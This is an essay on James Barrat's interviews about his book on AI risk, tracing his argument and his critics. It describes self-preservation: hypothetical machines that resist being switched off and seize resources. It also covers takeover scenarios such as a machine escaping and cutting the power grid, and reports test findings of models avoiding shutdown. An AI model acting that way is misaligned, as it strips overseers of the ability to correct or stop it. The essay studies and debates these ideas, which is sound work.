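# James Barrat's interviews about Our Final Invention, 2013–2015

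## The book and the interviews that followed it

James Barrat, an American documentary filmmaker, wrote *Our Final Invention: Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*, which Thomas Dunne Books published on 1 October 2013. In it he argued that scientists would build machines more intelligent than people within this century, and that nobody yet knew how to keep them under control. Over the following eighteen months he made the case on late-night radio, on podcasts, on breakfast television and in print, to audiences that had mostly come across the idea in films. Two of these interviews survive as full text, but most of the others survive only as recordings or hosts' summaries.

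### A filmmaker's change of mind

Barrat came to the subject as a reporter. He earned a philosophy degree from Davidson College in North Carolina in 1983, wrote plays and then scripts for National Geographic Television, and spent about twenty years making documentaries for American and British broadcasters. His documentary subjects included the Gospel of Judas, the tomb of Herod the Great and cave diving in the Bahamas. His authority in the interviews so depended on the people he had questioned and how fairly he reported what they said, rather than on technical work of his own.

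The first of those people were three men he filmed in 2000 for a television documentary about the making of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew. They were the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel. In a short account that opens his interview with Science Book a Day (2013), a blog about popular science books, Barrat recalled that Kurzweil and Brooks were "casually optimistic". Kurzweil told him that the arrival of intelligent machines "won't be some alien invasion of robots coming over the hill", because people would have made them. Clarke, at home in Sri Lanka, thought it "just a matter of time before machines dominate mankind".

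In the interview published as Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, Barrat conceded that Clarke "wasn't specific about what would happen" and had simply felt that humans would lose the struggle. One novelist's hunch is thin evidence, but Barrat seems to have treated it as a reason to ask more questions. He said it "went against everything I had thought about A.I.", so he began interviewing researchers.

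Accounts differ on how suddenly Barrat's views changed. The podcaster Nikola Danaylov (2013), in *James Barrat on the Singularity, AI and Our Final Invention*, wrote that the Clarke interview "transformed entirely" Barrat's views. *James Barrat on Our Final Invention* (2013), from the futurist blog 33rd Square, gives much the same account. Barrat himself later described a slower, messier change in *The journalist who saw the AI threat coming* (2026), a broadcast from WXXI, the public station in Rochester, New York. He recalled starting a book in about 2009 or 2010 that celebrated the internet as a kind of giant emerging brain, but he "kept hitting" what he called pockets of turbulence. One was Clarke's remark. Another was a habit he had noticed among AI experts, who would lecture for most of an hour and then mention, in the last five minutes, that the technology might destroy everyone.

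His memory of the details had drifted by then. He told WXXI's listeners that the book calls this habit "the five minute problem", but the chapter list in *Our Final Invention* (Barrat, 2013) has "The two-minute problem". He also credited Clarke with the remark that humans steer the future because they are the most intelligent creatures on the planet, a line he had used in both full-text interviews without mentioning Clarke. Most likely, Clarke raised a doubt in Barrat's mind in 2000, and research for the book turned it into a conviction a decade later. At a 2013 book event, which C-SPAN filmed and WXXI replayed, Barrat called the writing both enjoyable and harrowing, and said, "I went looking for a fish and I found a whale."

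### The thesis and its vocabulary

Barrat's thesis, as he told Smithsonian magazine, is that machines will equal human intelligence and then surpass it. Once they are better than people at AI research, he said, they will improve themselves very quickly, and they will seek resources and resist being switched off in pursuit of whatever goals they began with. He argued that people will lose control of such machines unless scientists first develop a way to understand them. This would not require malice, and Kirkus Reviews reported that the book draws a comparison with cars, which have no intent to kill anyone, though deaths may be a side effect of building them. Barrat named earlier writers who had given the same warning, and claimed to add the argument that people would also misuse AI on the way to human-level machines.

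A few terms recur in almost every interview. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is a machine as capable as a human across most intellectual tasks; Barrat also calls it "human-level AI". *Superintelligence* is a machine much more capable than any human across most of those tasks. The path from the first to the second is the *intelligence explosion*, an idea that goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing during the Second World War. A chapter of the book, which the website io9 reprinted as *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, sets out Good's reasoning from 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. The first such machine would be "the last invention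 that man need ever make", a phrase that Barrat's title echoes. Good added that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to control it, a condition that Barrat complains people usually leave out when they quote him. A very quick rise from human-level AI to superintelligence is a *hard takeoff*, and a gradual one is a *slow takeoff*.

The *singularity* is a wider and vaguer idea, a period when technology advances faster than people can understand it. Kurzweil popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* and expects the period to be good for humanity. Barrat agrees with him about much of what is coming but not about how it will end.

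Barrat uses *drives* to mean aims, such as self-protection and gaining resources, that a machine would adopt because they help with almost any goal. He took the idea from the AI developer Steve Omohundro. A machine need not have feelings to have drives in this sense. *Friendly AI* is AI designed so that its goals stay good for people. A *dual-use technology* can do great good and great harm; Barrat's standard example is nuclear fission. *Normalcy bias* is the tendency to assume that a disaster that has not happened yet never will. Barrat offered it as one explanation for the lack of alarm.

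### The hosts and their audiences

Barrat's first interview aired the night before publication on Coast to Coast AM, a programme known for covering UFOs and the paranormal. According to the programme's *Promise & Perils of AI*, the host, George Noory, also spoke that night with a reporter about surveillance by the National Security Agency, the American electronic spy agency. Noory's listeners already tended to believe that powerful institutions kept secrets, and the programme's staff noted Barrat's complaint that companies were developing AI out of public view.

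Danaylov's audience seemed harder to persuade. His podcast, *Singularity 1 on 1*, served people interested in the future that Kurzweil described, and Barrat had come to warn them that it might kill them. Danaylov had read an advance copy and called it "by far the most thoroughly researched and comprehensive" book against *The Singularity Is Near* that he had come across, which praised the research without endorsing the argument. He invited Barrat to account for his "abrupt change of mind and consequent fear of the singularity". The topics he listed for their 70 minutes included hard and slow takeoffs, how anyone could study AI before it existed, humanity's chances of survival and "the positive bias in the singularity community", so he was at least willing to let a guest criticise his own listeners. Science Book a Day interviewed Barrat six weeks later and did not challenge him. One of its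 five questions began, "It sounds like we're headed for trouble with AI."

Matt Miller brought the book to an audience that followed politics. Miller (2013) opened *Our Final Invention?*, a 41-minute conversation on his podcast *This...Is Interesting*, from the Los Angeles public radio station KCRW, by admitting that he had become obsessed with the risks of "runaway" AI. The station also offered the episode, as Miller's *TII* (2013), to listeners of *Left, Right & Center*, the political discussion show he co-hosted. On the same day, 18 December 2013, he devoted his column in *The Washington Post* to the subject.

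That column, Miller's *Artificial intelligence* (2013), did more than any other early coverage to make the book's subject a public question. Miller conceded that the subject sounded like science fiction "or the ravings of a crank", but told readers that if they read just one book that made them face "scary high-tech realities", it should be Barrat's. This was limited praise, since there were few such books to choose from. Miller had jokingly asked Barrat whether he was buying his family a refuge on a desert island. Barrat replied that it was "alarming how many people" in senior positions in AI had "bug out" houses to flee to. He gave no names or number, so nobody can check the remark. Miller ended by asking President Obama to announce a commission on AI in the next State of the Union address, but Obama's address in January contained no such proposal.

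January 2014 was the busiest month. Barrat appeared on *CBS This Morning* with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University who had reviewed the book for *The New Yorker*. Davidson College's *CBS This Morning* (2014), a notice for alumni, confirms that they appeared together, and 33rd Square's *James Barrat and Gary Marcus on Artificial Intelligence* (2014) shows that the segment had aired by 6 January. Marcus agreed that the subject was important but thought the field fell well short of its publicity. At the end of the month Barrat joined two computer scientists for a panel on public radio in Charlotte, North Carolina. WFAE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2014) linked the discussion to the news that week that Google had bought an AI company.

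In between, Barrat appeared on *Surprisingly Free*, a technology-policy podcast. The bloggers of the Technology Liberation Front, who carried the episode, say their purpose is to keep politicians' hands off the internet. Barrat wanted more public oversight of AI, so this audience had a clear reason to disagree with him. The bloggers' summary only lists topics, including friendly AI and the work of Google, IBM and government agencies, so it doesn't show whether anyone disagreed.

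Other broadcasters paired Barrat with more sympathetic company. A notice from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) describes a BBC radio discussion between Barrat and the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, who shared his worry. They explained why a kill switch or Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would not be enough to make a superintelligent machine safe. The discussion was probably the *Business Daily* programme broadcast on the BBC World Service on 12 February 2014. In May, Leo Laporte, whose audience was largely technology enthusiasts, interviewed Barrat on TWiT's *Triangulation 152* (2014).

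### After Hawking and Musk

Until the autumn of 2014, interviewers usually invited Barrat because of his book. Then more famous people took up its theme. Elon Musk's remarks about AI caused a stir in late October. On 2 December the BBC published *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, in which the physicist, answering a question about an upgrade to his communication system, said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". CNN interviewed Barrat about the warning that day, and *Time* put him on a list of five "very smart people" who feared an AI apocalypse.

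Hawking made the same argument Good had made in 1965 and brought no new evidence. CIO's *Stephen Hawking says AI could 'end human race'* quotes him as saying that a machine would "re-design itself at an ever-increasing rate". He also thought that the AI of the day posed no threat. But his warning let a host open an interview by citing him. A year earlier, Miller had felt obliged to assure his readers that the people who worried about AI were not cranks.

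The NESS's *The Future Threat of AI* (2014), a sceptical commentary of 12 December, predicted that the two names would keep the media busy "for a day or two", but interest continued into March 2015, when Barrat gave a public talk in New Jersey and two more interviews within ten days. The College of New Jersey's *Center Hosts "Artificial Intelligence — Promise, Peril and Ethics" on March 2, 2015* (2015) introduced the subject of the talk by citing Hawking, Musk and an open letter from hundreds of experts. Interfaith Radio's *The Dangers and Divinity of Artificial Intelligence* (2015), made for listeners interested in religion, also opened with Hawking and featured Barrat alongside Anne Foerst, a professor of theology and computer science. The last host of the period was Stephen Euin Cobb of The Future And You (2015), a self-described transhumanist. Barrat had told *Smithsonian* that transhumanists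 were among the groups most likely to try to refute him.

### What survives

The table lists the dated appearances. *Smithsonian*'s interview probably dates from January 2014, because its introduction mentions that drones may soon deliver Amazon's packages, a plan the company announced in December 2013. The date of *The American Prospect*'s interview with Barrat is uncertain.

| Date | Outlet and host | Length | Surviving record |
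|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2013 | Coast to Coast AM, George Noory | Not stated | Programme's summary, with some direct quotation |
| 1 October 2013 | *Singularity 1 on 1*, Danaylov | 70 minutes | Audio, video and host's summary; no transcript |
| 15 November 2013 | Science Book a Day | Five questions | Full text |
| 18 December 2013 (posted) | *This...Is Interesting*, Miller | 41 minutes | Audio, host's introduction and newspaper column |
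| By 6 January 2014 | *CBS This Morning*, with Gary Marcus | Not stated | Summary by 33rd Square |
| January 2014 | *Connections*, Evan Dawson | Not stated | Host's recollection on WXXI in 2026 |
| 7 January 2014 | *Surprisingly Free* | Not stated | Short summary by the Technology Liberation Front |
| Probably January 2014 | Smithsonian magazine | Long interview | Full text |
| 30 January 2014 | WFAE, panel | Not stated | Programme description |
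| 12 February 2014 | BBC World Service, *Business Daily* | Not stated | Probably the discussion that FHI summarised |
| 23 February 2014 | *Capital Gazette*, Theresa Winslow | Newspaper article | Headline and a few biographical details |
| 19 May 2014 | *Triangulation*, Leo Laporte, TWiT | Not stated | Recording |
| 2 December 2014 | CNN | Not stated | Video listing |
| 4 March 2015 | Interfaith Radio, with Anne Foerst | Not stated | Programme description |
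| From 11 March 2015 | The Future And You, Stephen Euin Cobb | 30 minutes (first of two parts) | Recording and description |

Barrat was most likely to face an informed challenge on the programmes that paired him with another expert, but only brief descriptions of those programmes remain. The two full texts come from interviews in which the interviewer asked short, friendly questions and let him talk.

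Summaries can also change what a guest said. Coast to Coast AM staff wrote in their summary that Barrat expected computers to become "both self-aware and self-improving" in the 2020s. Miller also referred to "self-aware, self-improving machines" when he introduced his episode. Barrat does not predict in either full-text interview that machines will become self-aware, and his argument does not depend on it. In Smithsonian magazine, he asked readers to imagine machines that rival human intelligence "in as little as a decade", which is the early end of a range rather than a forecast for the 2020s.

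## Why he said smarter machines would take control

Barrat gave much the same argument to every host. He never numbered its steps, and most of them come from a single interview, but together they form a chain:

1. Scientists will eventually build machines that are better than people at AI research, he told Smithsonian magazine.
2. Those machines will then improve themselves quickly, and he told Coast to Coast AM that "there's no real ceiling on that".
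3. Whatever goal they start with, they will develop drives to protect themselves and gain resources. He took this step from Omohundro and gave it to Smithsonian magazine.
4. Humans steer the future because they are the smartest creatures on the planet, so something smarter would steer it instead. He used this line in Smithsonian magazine and with Science Book a Day.
5. Intelligence does not bring benevolence, another point he made to Smithsonian magazine.

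Barrat named chess, space exploration and picking stocks as goals that a self-improving machine might start with. He did not work through any of them, but his premises can easily be applied to chess. Suppose programmers build a machine to play the best chess it can, and it is also better than they are at AI research. It rewrites its own code, because a better program wins more games, and each new version is better at finding the next improvement. Soon it is far more capable than its builders. More processors would let it calculate further ahead, so it tries to get them and the money and electricity to run them. It also tries to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't win games while off. People who want the electricity for something else are in its way. It plans better than they do, and its goal of playing good chess gives it no reason to spare them.

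Seth Baum (2013), in *Our Final Invention: Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?*, a review on *Scientific American*'s guest blog, took the same example to its extreme, in which the machine converts the galaxy into a supercomputer for calculating moves. Baum, who runs a research institute on global catastrophes, admitted that the logic was absurd but thought it held anyway, because the machine would have no sense of absurdity to stop it.

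### Could machines improve themselves?

As evidence for the first step, Barrat listed things that machines already did better than people, including chess, navigation, search and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He expected AI research to join the list eventually. But a different program did almost every task on it. As Baum explained, "narrow" AI can outsmart people only at the one task it is good at, so a longer list of narrow successes does not produce a machine that can do research.

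Barrat makes a better argument in the book, where he appeals to the Church-Turing hypothesis. It holds that a very simple idealised computer can carry out any calculation that a step-by-step procedure can. If thinking is such a procedure, a computer can think, "unless there's something mystical or magical about human thinking". This is a good reason to believe that human-level AI is possible, but it doesn't show when such AI will arrive or what it will cost.

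Barrat quoted I. J. Good, who thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human intellect could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Barrat said superintelligence would cost "a few dollars more". Good's figure was a guess, but much of the case for a rapid rise in machine intelligence depends on it being roughly right. If the next step up from human level costs a thousand times as much, the rise will be slow.

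Barrat argued more loosely on late-night radio, telling Coast to Coast AM that a machine "marginally smarter than the average human" would quickly become much smarter. But the average human can't do AI research, and a marginally smarter one probably couldn't either. His wording in *Smithsonian* avoids this problem because the process there starts only when machines surpass people at AI research. He also spoke of machines "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are", but there is no scale of intelligence on which such a number would be meaningful. He didn't need the number, since a machine with a much smaller lead could still outplan its owners.

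Barrat seems to have expected the rise to be fast. Danaylov, who discussed takeoffs with him, did not record which kind he thought likelier. Elsewhere Barrat said that the machines would improve "very quickly" and that superintelligence "won't be far behind" human-level AI, which suggests a hard takeoff, but he gave no timescale in either full-text interview. The speed matters a good deal to his conclusion, because a slow takeoff would give people years to study weaker machines and learn from mistakes, while in a hard one they could be unable to recover from the first serious mistake. Danaylov also noted that Barrat saw AI as more like ballistic missiles than video games. He gave no reasons, but a company can repair a faulty game after releasing it, while nobody can repair a missile after launch.

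Baum doubted that any of this would be so dramatic. He was a friendly critic, and disclosed that he knew Barrat, that the book cited his research and that he was an unpaid adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which the book discusses at length. He wrote that AI would certainly progress but "might not end up as radically transformative as Barrat and others expect". He named nothing that would prevent such a transformation, so he was expressing uncertainty more than making a counterargument. He was just as unsure that it wouldn't happen, and allowed that a transformative AI might arrive in ten years.

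His doubt is a stronger objection to Barrat's confidence than to Barrat's reasoning. Barrat told *Smithsonian* what the machines "will" do at nearly every step, but each step adds uncertainty. If each of the five steps has an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, the conclusion has only about a 33 percent chance. Baum would reply that even a far smaller risk deserves attention. He rated a major AI event as much more probable than a major asteroid impact, which NASA already took seriously.

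Good himself originally accepted the first two steps without sharing Barrat's fears. His 1965 paper opened with the claim that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Barrat counted Good among the optimists until Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a biographical note that Good had written in 1998 and never read aloud. Good still believed that machines could improve themselves, but in the note, written in the third person, he suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction". He thought that competition between countries would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

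### Drives without feelings

Barrat took his account of what smarter machines would do next from Omohundro, a computer scientist with a doctorate in physics. Omohundro's 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* also starts from a chess-playing robot, which is probably where Barrat got the example. Omohundro reasoned that the robot would pursue whatever helped it play chess. Besides trying to survive and gather resources, it would use what it had efficiently and protect the goal itself, because a future version that cared about something else would stop playing chess. A capable enough machine would work all this out without anyone programming it to.

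Barrat repeated the parts about resources and survival. In *Smithsonian* he said that the machines would avoid "failure modes, like being switched off or unplugged", and would "beg, borrow, steal and worse" to get what they needed. He also called these drives "much like our own", which is a little misleading. People fear death even when they have nothing left to do, whereas the chess machine avoids the off switch only because it can't win games while it is off.

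The strength of the drives therefore depends on the goal. A machine built to play as much good chess as possible, forever, can always use another processor, while one built to play a single game, with a minute for each move and a fixed set of chips, has much less to gain from stealing anything. Barrat's claim that the drives would appear whatever the goal is too strong. But limits like these only reduce the problem, because engineers would have to set them correctly and make sure they survived when the machine rewrote its own code.

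Gary Marcus challenged this step in his *New Yorker* review of 24 October 2013, questioning whether every sufficiently complex system with a goal inherently has a drive to survive and gather resources. He pointed out that the AI of the day had no such drives, and he was right. A chess program of 2013 could not have resisted being unplugged, because it represented nothing except the board. Its good behaviour is therefore limited evidence about a machine that understood it could be unplugged. Barrat's claim is also hard to test. If the drives appear only in "sufficiently" capable systems, and nobody says how capable that is, no existing system can count against it. Marcus conceded that machines' goals might change as they grew smarter, and he thought Barrat was right to raise the question.

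Researchers have since reported that, in artificial tests, some AI models try to avoid being shut down or replaced. Marcus's observation therefore no longer holds as a general statement about AI, though such tests are weaker evidence than behaviour in ordinary use.

### Indifference, malice and zoo animals

The chess machine does not need to dislike anyone to act as it does in the story. Barrat made this point to *Smithsonian* by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist at MIRI, who said that an AI would neither love nor hate people but could use their atoms for something else. Later in the interview, Barrat said that humans have "a biological basis for aggression that machines lack". His argument differs from the plots of most films about AI, in which the machine resents its makers.

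His language sometimes blurred the distinction. He warned of "super-intelligent psychopaths", although he explained that he meant "creatures without moral compasses". A psychopath lacks something that people ordinarily have, whereas a machine would have no morals unless someone managed to add them. Barrat thought that adding them would be extremely hard, because moral norms vary between cultures, change over time and depend on context. That explains why a perfect moral code is out of reach, but it is a weaker reason to doubt that engineers could manage something more modest, such as a machine that doesn't kill people, since most cultures largely agree that killing is wrong.

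On Coast to Coast AM, Barrat compared how smarter machines might treat humans with how humans treat animals. He said people keep less intelligent creatures in cages, zoos and marine parks, or drive them towards extinction, and "we don't hold them in high regard". A machine thousands of times smarter, he said, might decide that humans were not "worth the resources we consume".

Most of these examples suit his purpose poorly. People pay to look at zoo animals and employ keepers to feed them, so they are interested in the animals, if not always kind to them. The endangered species fit much better. Farmers who clear a forest usually have nothing against the animals in it. They want the land, and the animals lose their habitat as a side effect. Ants on a building site would be a clearer example still, because the builders may not even notice them.

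Dogs are an apparent exception, since they often live very well with their more intelligent owners, but people evolved to care for the young and the helpless, and they bred dogs over thousands of years to be good company. The chess machine has no such history. All these cases suggest that a weaker creature's fate depends on what the stronger one values, which intelligence alone does not determine. This supports Barrat's claim that intelligence does not bring benevolence. It also allows a hopeful reply, because people will design the machines, whereas no animal had any say in what humans would value.

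His line about steering the future is also incomplete, because being the smartest rarely puts anyone in charge among humans. The claim looks stronger between species, but even there Baum credited human dominance to "our smarts (and our capable hands)". A chess machine would need some equivalent of hands, such as money, access to other computers or people willing to do what it asked. Barrat seems to have assumed that a clever enough machine would find one, which might not be very hard with an internet connection.

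### The black box

Barrat had another reason to doubt that people could stay in control. According to the host's list of topics and 33rd Square, he told Danaylov that true intelligence is an inherently unpredictable "black box". He explains his reasoning in the book, but neither account includes it.

The passage concerns artificial neural networks, programs loosely modelled on the brain. Each consists of many simple units, and the strength of every connection between them is a number called a weight. Programmers show the network large amounts of data rather than writing rules for it, and training adjusts the weights until the network finds the patterns. Good had become interested in the idea in 1960, when IBM asked him to evaluate an early example called the Perceptron. Barrat wrote that anyone can read the weights and the output, but nobody understands what happens in between. He concluded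 that the output "can't ever be predicted", and that such systems can therefore never be "truly and verifiably 'safe'".

He was right that people did not understand how these networks worked inside, but his conclusion goes too far. Engineers can test a network on a million examples and predict quite accurately how often it will go wrong on similar ones. But they can't guarantee its behaviour in situations unlike any they have tried, and a machine more intelligent than its testers would probably create many of those.

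The black-box claim also fits awkwardly with Barrat's main proposal. He told Danaylov, in words that 33rd Square quoted, that before people share the planet with superintelligent machines "we really need to develop a science for understanding it". That is only worth attempting if such intelligence can be at least partly understood, so calling it "inherently" unpredictable was probably an exaggeration. The claim is easier to reconcile with his prediction that machines would protect themselves. A beginner who plays a chess grandmaster can't foresee the moves but can be almost certain of the result. In the same way, Barrat could claim to know roughly what a superintelligent machine would want without knowing how it would get it.

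### How his dates fared

Barrat gave dates for this less often than some of his hosts did. The summary from Coast to Coast AM put self-aware, self-improving machines in the 2020s. In his interview with Smithsonian magazine, Barrat imagined that in "as little as a decade", or by about January 2024, half a dozen companies and nations would have computers that "rival or surpass human intelligence". According to 33rd Square, he shared most of Kurzweil's timeline, and Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2029.

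No computer matched people in every area in January 2024, but that was only the earliest date he had in mind. The 2020s have three years left. Researchers may never settle whether any machine is self-aware, because they have no agreed test for it. Self-improvement is easier to measure, and his date for it has proved surprisingly accurate.

The best evidence comes from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Ben Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to help from AI, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it. The estimate of the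 speed-up is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

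METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that, by naive extrapolation, AI systems were perhaps less than a year from full recursive self-improvement, in which they build their own successors. He added that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

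Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the laboratory's AI research. AI was automating some components of the work, but humans remained involved. On 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind its growing capabilities. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) explains the term as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. On that definition, the two statements are compatible, because AI can do much of the work on some components while the slowest human steps still set the overall pace.

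In 2013 Barrat was describing machines that were better than people at AI research and improved themselves, whereas the systems of 2026 speed up researchers who still direct the work. So far, doubling the pace over a year or so looks more like a slow takeoff than a hard one. But it is also the beginning of the process that he and Good described, and it makes Baum's doubt harder to defend than it was in 2013. A sceptic now has to explain why AI's help with its own development should level off.

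### The argument restated for generative AI

Barrat published a second book on the subject in September 2025, *The Intelligence Explosion*, subtitled *When AI Beats Humans at Everything*. By then he could point to AI products that his readers used. Three chapters cover the intelligence explosion, and another covers the alignment problem, the difficulty of making a machine's goals match what is good for people. In his own summary, *How To Maintain Dominance Over Artificial Intelligence*, he starts with generative AI, which produces text and pictures, and calls it a black box that even its designers can't explain. He quotes Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook: "We have absolutely no idea how it works."

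Barrat's newer evidence is what he calls emergent properties. As generative models grow, he writes, they pick up skills that nobody programmed into them, such as translating languages and writing code. This supports his case in a way that the *Jeopardy!* machine could not, because a single system acquires many abilities, including writing code, which AI research requires. He also suggests that complex systems might develop "strange new motivations" that their creators never imagined. This worry differs from Omohundro's, which concerns drives that are dangerous because they are predictable.

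The main steps of his argument have barely changed, though he is more careful about the timing. In 2013 he said superintelligence "won't be far behind" human-level AI. In the later summary, things "could escalate quickly" if people ever reach human-level AI. Publishers Weekly's review of *The Intelligence Explosion* quotes him still describing a superintelligence "a million times more intelligent" than humans.

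Instead of chess, he uses Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns all matter into paperclips, and the example of a machine that eliminates cancer by killing people. He adds that common sense "is not something AI has ever demonstrated". That was already wrong in 2025, when any leading chatbot could have explained why killing the patients is not a cure. But the argument never depended on a machine misunderstanding its instructions. The chess machine could know exactly what its builders meant and still take their electricity, because its goal is to win games.

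## The doubts put to him and how he answered

Barrat often raised the objections to his argument himself, because few of his known hosts did. When Smithsonian magazine asked him to sum up his idea, he added, unprompted, "And no, this isn't science fiction." The magazine came closest to a challenge when it asked who was most likely to try to refute him, which let him choose his opponents and describe their views himself. Reviewers challenged him more strongly. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also did so indirectly in 2014, when he attacked warnings about dangerous AI without naming Barrat.

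### Science fiction

Barrat supported his denial with his list of tasks, from chess to theorem proving, that machines already did better than people. Brooks (2015), in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, argued that computers had not really mastered even chess, and called what they did performance without competence. The chess programs of the day could beat any human by searching huge numbers of possible moves and scoring the resulting positions, but they couldn't explain a good move to a student and had no idea that they were playing a game.

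John Walker, who had programmed computers since the 1960s, drew a more worrying lesson from the same history. In his review of Barrat's book for Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), he recalled that people once thought only a machine with human-level intelligence could recognise faces, translate languages or play grandmaster chess. Then computing power became cheap enough to "brute force" many of these problems. Walker wondered whether general intelligence could be achieved the same way.

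Brooks was right about the chess programs of 2015. But a single chatbot can now explain a chess move, translate the explanation and write a program to play the game. Much of that progress came from greater computing power, though researchers also needed new methods, as Brooks had said they would.

Barrat told Science Book a Day that the danger was "not just a Hollywood movie". In Mountain Beltway's *A conversation with James Barrat* (2017), he said that movies had "inoculated us from real concern about AI" because audiences had so often watched humans beat the robots. That is plausible, but he offered no evidence for it, and films may equally have led people to take the danger seriously.

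The *Terminator* films certainly coloured how people understood Barrat. *Smithsonian* illustrated his interview with a still from one of them. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, wrote in *Is Skynet Inevitable?* that Barrat thought Skynet, the murderous computer in those films, was "practically inevitable". Yet in *The Busy Child*, the book's opening chapter, Barrat calls it an "anthropomorphic fallacy" to assume that a superintelligent machine would be homicidal like Skynet, and points out that a hurricane isn't trying to kill anyone either.

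The same chapter opens with a story that could pass for science fiction. An AI on a supercomputer rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3 percent more intelligent each time. Within two days it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human. The arithmetic works. About 234 improvements of 3 percent multiply to a thousand, and two days allows roughly twelve minutes for each. But the story assumes that the two-hundredth improvement is as easy to find as the first, and the chapter gives no reason to think so.

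Later in the story, the machine escapes and builds microscopic factories that copy themselves. Barrat writes that if each copy took a minute and a half, there would be more than 68 billion factories after ten hours. At that rate, they would pass 68 billion in under an hour. His total fits a copying time of about 17 minutes. Walker found other "goofs" in the book, including "Newton's second law of thermodynamics", but judged that none invalidated the argument. The copying error doesn't either, because the argument depends only on a machine being able to plan better than people, not on it being able to rebuild the planet atom by atom.

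Barrat was still warning of nanobots when he returned to WXXI in May 2026. A listener asked how AI would actually destroy civilisation, and he suggested that it could take down the electrical grid, so that food supplies failed, or build nanobots. He conceded that some of this got "science fiction ish". Another listener asked why a machine that resists being turned off would cut the power. Barrat replied that it might black out the East Coast from California, or find its own source of energy. The first answer makes sense, but the second, "it will find an independent way", could be given to any practical objection. A third listener dismissed the nanobots as science fiction, and Barrat responded by talking about cooperation with China.

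### Why the experts were quiet

*Smithsonian* asked Barrat why more hadn't been done about the danger from AI. He said some experts thought human-level AI was too far off to worry about. Many also won contracts from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and didn't want to raise issues they considered political. He also blamed normalcy bias, the tendency to underestimate threats that haven't happened before.

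Only one of these reasons, that human-level AI is far off, bears on whether the experts were right. A researcher might keep quiet to protect a contract, or out of normalcy bias, the lazy assumption that tomorrow will be like today, and still be correct that there is nothing to fear. Normalcy bias leads people to ignore false alarms as well as real ones. To show that the silent experts were wrong, Barrat had to find a mistake in their reasons.

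The doubters' reasons were often quite good. Walker wrote that the phrase "artificial intelligence" still provoked "an almost visceral response of scepticism" in his generation, which had sat through decades of failed forecasts. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years. Someone who had heard such promises for forty years could discount the next one without any cognitive bias. A 2014 review on the Quicksilber blog added that computers seemed to suffer more glitches as they grew more complicated. The reviewer thought this might make human-level AI harder to build than Barrat expected, or more likely to get out of control.

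Walker was sceptical but admitted to being "oddly ambivalent", because he found it difficult to see why an intelligence explosion would not follow if human-level AI ever did arrive. Failed forecasts are evidence about when such a machine will come, but they are little evidence about how it would behave.

The sharpest criticism of how Barrat handled disagreement came from the Bayesian Investor Blog (2014). Its author, an investor named Peter, accepted much of the case for concern but found Barrat "insufficiently curious" about why so many experts disagreed, and too ready to dismiss them as unable or unwilling to think clearly. In Peter's experience, critics who ignored one step of the argument had often already rejected another. Many people who had worked on AGI, for example, thought it too improbable that a machine would become superintelligent within hours. If it took years, the first such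 machine would be less likely to take over the world. Peter wanted to know whether someone who put the chance of a takeover at 1 percent should worry. He thought Barrat wrote only for readers who could be persuaded that doom was almost certain unless the first AGI was built right.

Barrat's descriptions of the researchers also changed from one interview to the next. In Miller's paraphrase, Barrat found that everyone in the field knew of the risk but "no one spends any time on it". Barrat told *Smithsonian* that "a lot of A.I. makers are doing something" and pointed to the scientists who advised MIRI. When Science Book a Day asked what feedback researchers had given him, he said that those he had interviewed for the book were "behind it".

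The first two accounts might both be roughly true if most researchers knew of the problem and a small minority worked on it. Miller may also have made a looser remark sound absolute. The claim that Barrat's interviewees supported the book is harder to accept. When *Smithsonian* asked Barrat who would try to refute him, he first named Kurzweil, whom he had interviewed twice. Researchers who agreed to discuss safety with him did not endorse his conclusion by doing so.

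Brooks had told Barrat in 2000 that robots would be allies, and in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014) he told everyone to "relax". He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. His example was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner made by a company he had co-founded. It finds its way around furniture and circles a patch of floor until the dirt is gone, but it can't distinguish a person from any other obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist. To harm people deliberately, a machine would need intentions of its own, a grasp of human motives and something like hands. Motherboard called his argument "an excellent case" against fear-mongering.

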